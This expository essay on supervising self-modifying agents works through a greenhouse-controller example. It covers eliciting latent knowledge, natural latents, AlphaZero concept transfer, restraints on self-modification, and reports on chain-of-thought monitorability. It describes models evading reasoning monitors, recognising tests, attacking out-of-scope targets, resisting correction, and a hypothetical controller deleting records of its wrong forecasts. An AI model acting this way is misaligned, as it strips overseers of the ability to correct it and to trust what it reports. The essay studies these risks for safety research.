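Even if the controller accepted every correction, someone would first have to notice that it needed correcting. The grower supervises it through instructions, tests and permissions, which all use the terms of the model its makers supplied. Once the controller replaces that model, it makes its decisions in other terms. In an ontological crisis, the agent can't tell what its goal refers to. Its supervisors can face a similar difficulty even when the agent's new model works well.

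### Rules that no longer cover what the agent controls

Suppose the grower gives the controller three rules: keep the air between 16 and 28 degrees, keep the humidity between 60 and 85 per cent, and open the vent only to stay within those limits. As built, the controller models only two conditions of the air, temperature and humidity, so the first two rules cover every condition of the air that it can aim at.

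Now suppose the controller has an ethylene detector and a variable for the gas. It can keep the vent shut through a cold night, holding the air at 22 degrees and 70 per cent humidity while ethylene builds up. It could do this on purpose to ripen the last tomatoes, harming the young plants at the other end of the house. All three rules permit this. A badly burning heater also gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill a person working inside, and the rules don't cover that gas either.

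The third rule also forbids the controller from opening the vent to let out ethylene, although that would save the crop. If the grower drops the rule, the controller may open the vent for any reason, including ones the grower has never heard of.

Tests have a similar gap, because the makers never decided what the controller should do at a given level of ethylene and so have no correct answers to compare the results with. They could check all 612,060 combinations of readings from the three original sensors. Adding a detector with 101 possible readings raises the number to about 62 million, which would still take only 17 hours to test at a millisecond each.

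If the grower asks the controller why it opened the vent, the answer "Variable 17 rose above 0.4" might be true, but it wouldn't help. The grower needs an explanation in familiar terms, which requires translating from the controller's model.

### Two ways to answer a supervisor's question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how one might train such a translator. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted pictures. Some plans lead to good pictures only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict those pictures correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the pictures don't show it. The same applies to a controller that correctly predicts a green share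 of 100 per cent because a green card will be in front of its camera.

To get at this knowledge, one could add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Are the plants healthy?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the AI's model that corresponds to the plants' condition and puts it in the grower's terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted picture. Their answers agree wherever people judge correctly. If a green card hides a sick crop, the translator reports that the plants are sick, but the simulator reports them as healthy.

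Errors in the training data favour the simulator. If the grower makes a predictable mistake in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator can match all 1,000 answers, but the translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the translator, and find a counterexample to each. One penalises complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which might take 5,000 bits, while a translator for a simple predictor might take only 1,000. But if the predictor describes the crop molecule by molecule, the translator might take 20,000 bits, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

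They regard a penalty for computing time as more hopeful, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but it may fail for a similar reason. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible. Its answers vary, but they don't reveal what the predictor represents.

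These are arguments about what could happen, without measurements of how often it does. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their results don't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from mismatched concepts, and mentioned both 50 per cent and 5 per cent as possibilities.

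### When a translation must exist

A reporter can translate only if the agent's model determines the answer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which this is guaranteed. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. In the greenhouse, the observations could be the state of the leaves in the east and west halves, and the hidden variable $N$ could be whether ethylene is present.

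A hidden variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that the variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid N) = P(X_1 \mid N)\,P(X_2 \mid N)$$

Once we know whether there was gas, yellow leaves in the east tell us nothing more about the west. The second condition is *redundancy*, which means that either observation alone is enough to determine the variable:

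$$H(N \mid X_1) = H(N \mid X_2) = 0$$

Suppose another agent, such as the grower, explains the same observations with a different hidden variable $G$ that also satisfies mediation. Then $G$ determines $N$. For any fixed value of $G$, the two halves of the house are independent, yet one can work out $N$ from either half and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $N$ has a single value for each value of $G$.

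Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of hidden variable has this guarantee. The other agent might use the state of the eastern leaves as its only hidden variable, because this trivially accounts for the connection between east and west. A translation is then possible only if the eastern leaves determine $N$. If the agent used the western leaves instead, they would have to determine $N$ too. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

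Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Let $\varepsilon_G$ be the information about one half of the house that the other half still provides to someone who knows $G$, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be the uncertainty about $N$ that remains after seeing either half. Then

$$H(N \mid G) \le \varepsilon_G + 2\varepsilon_N$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias that someone flips 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore work out which side that was, with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

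In the greenhouse, suppose that ethylene is present half the time and that each half of the house indicates this correctly 99 per cent of the time. The uncertainty $\varepsilon_N$ is then 0.08 bits, and a grower with a concept that fully explains the connection is left with at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the gas is present. If each half is right only 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because the grower starts with only one bit of uncertainty.

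The guarantee also disappears if the grower has no concept that explains why the two halves yellow together. At 99 per cent accuracy, this leaves 0.86 bits of the connection unexplained, so the limit rises to 1.02 bits. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the grower can work out the controller's new concept from the old vocabulary. It is more useful in the other direction. If the grower writes a rule in terms of a natural latent, and the controller's new model fully explains the same observations, that model must still determine whether the controller is following the rule.

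Hidden facts are harder to translate. If a healthy crop and a sick crop behind a card produce the same pictures, the pictures don't determine which is present, so the crop's health is not a natural latent of the pictures. The grower would need other observations, such as the weight of the harvest. Even where a translation must exist, someone has to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

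### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, provides some evidence that people can find such translations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

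They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. Let $z_t^+$ be that state at step $t$ of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and $z_t^-$ its state at the same step of a line it rejected. They looked for a vector $v$ with

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step, and chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps the concept simple. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.)

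The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned them, and removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal description of the concepts, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

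| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles to solving 47 per cent. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which weakens the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

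Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the gains are whole numbers that add up to 11 over 13 concepts, with eight rises and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of about seven. This is still reasonable evidence that the grandmasters improved, but it doesn't show why. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the four grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

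The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so their answer was marked wrong.

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so its move could serve as the right answer. The greenhouse has no comparable standard, so a grower who learned to predict when the controller opens the vent could follow the controller but would still have to judge whether opening the vent was right.

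### Reading a model's written reasoning

Language models seem easier to follow, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another program can check this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its GPT-6 Astra model could be monitored in this way compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. One reason for concern is that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instructions in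 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

These results show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI states that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also used simulated systems, Astra often attacked targets outside its task even though it recognised the task's limits in its written reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have detected the problem. Astra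 did this much less often when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. Such a rule would also help the grower, because it covers uses of the vent that nobody has thought of.

Six months earlier, in March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control its chain of thought in only 0.3 per cent of cases, which OpenAI considered encouraging. That figure applies to chains of 10,000 characters, and control is harder in longer chains, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the September results. The March study also found that a common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) greatly reduced this control. But in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training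 on text from other models. They also found that better base language models, and models with some changes of architecture, can solve more problems without writing anything down. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the method until people could read none of a model's reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, though he notes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

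None of these tests measures whether a model uses concepts that people lack. A model could hide a plan that people would easily understand, or it could write openly about the greenhouse but have no word for the variable that determined its decision. Written reasoning therefore helps people follow unfamiliar concepts only if the model can explain them.

### Whether corrections still take hold

Supervisors can sometimes correct an agent they don't fully understand, as long as it still learns from what they tell it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (June 2026) that safety depends on this ability to learn as well as on present behaviour. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still take in new information from people after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

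An agent can lose the ability to take correction without trying to resist anyone. The controller might delete a variable for leaf damage because it no longer improves the forecast, and then have no way to represent the grower's complaint about damaged leaves. It might give the grower's corrections less and less weight because they lower its score. Or it might adopt an approval rule that rejects any edit restoring that weight. In each case, it could still pass its usual tests.

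Wang, Dorchen and Jin support the argument with a small experiment on artificial data. One learner stopped training at a set limit, and another of the same type continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same set of corrections then raised accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points in the first learner and by 0.44 in the second. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but the reported spread around each figure is more than five times the difference. Neither learner rewrote its own methods, either. Wang, Dorchen and Jin present the experiment as an illustration, and the case for teachability still rests mainly on the argument.

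The grower could test whether the controller generalizes from corrections by correcting its forecasts for ten nights and checking whether its forecasts for similar nights also change. If only those ten change, the controller has stored the corrections as exceptions. Designers could require an agent to pass such a test before each change to itself, and to keep some capacity in reserve for corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that this would reduce performance somewhat.

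### What the restraints guarantee and what they cost

Designers can restrict how an agent changes itself in several ways:

| Restraint | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capacity | With enough examples, measured error is close to true error for every predictor within reach | Independent examples from a process that doesn't change | Any model above the limit, even if it is correct |
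| Protected approval rule | No change takes effect without passing the rule | The agent can't alter the rule, avoid it or falsify its inputs | Improvements that the rule can't recognise |
| Staged changes with outside review | A person examines each change before it spreads | Harm appears during the trial, and the reviewer can recognise it | Speed, and changes that no reviewer can follow |
| Reversible changes | Supervisors can restore an earlier program | Someone notices the harm in time, and the old program is intact | Changes with lasting physical effects |
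| Test of response to correction | The agent still learns from the corrections in the test | Later corrections resemble those in the test | Some performance |

A limit on capacity restricts how many patterns an agent can fit, but not how unfamiliar its concepts can be. A threshold rule has the same VC dimension whether its variable is the temperature or something nobody can name. The guarantee in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* also depends on how the agent handles its data. If the controller deleted the test records for nights it had forecast wrongly, its measured error would fall and the guarantee would no longer hold.

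Protecting the approval rule from changes avoids an endless series of rules that approve other rules, but the protection has to come from outside the program that the agent can edit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest hardware limits, external approval and logs that reveal tampering, and note that each has weaknesses. A protected rule also keeps its original vocabulary, so people need some way to revise the rule.

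Outside review can bring in new vocabulary, because the reviewer may learn from the trial. The grower could let the controller use its ethylene rule in one greenhouse out of ten, limiting immediate damage to a tenth of the crop. But a grower who can examine two changes a week can review only about a hundred of the thousands that a program can propose in a night, even after a year. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted a broadly similar delay for security reasons. It kept a significant number of its Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they met a stricter standard, and moved safety research to the new systems first.

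A trial is also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The grower could make trials harder to recognise by running them unannounced and under normal conditions.

Reversible changes allow the most experimentation, since the controller can try an unfamiliar idea before anyone understands it. The grower should keep the earlier program where the controller can't edit it, and check that it still works with any new hardware. Restoring the earlier program won't revive dead plants, though, and it may delete the ethylene variable that explained why they died. The grower should therefore store the controller's records and new definitions separately from the program.
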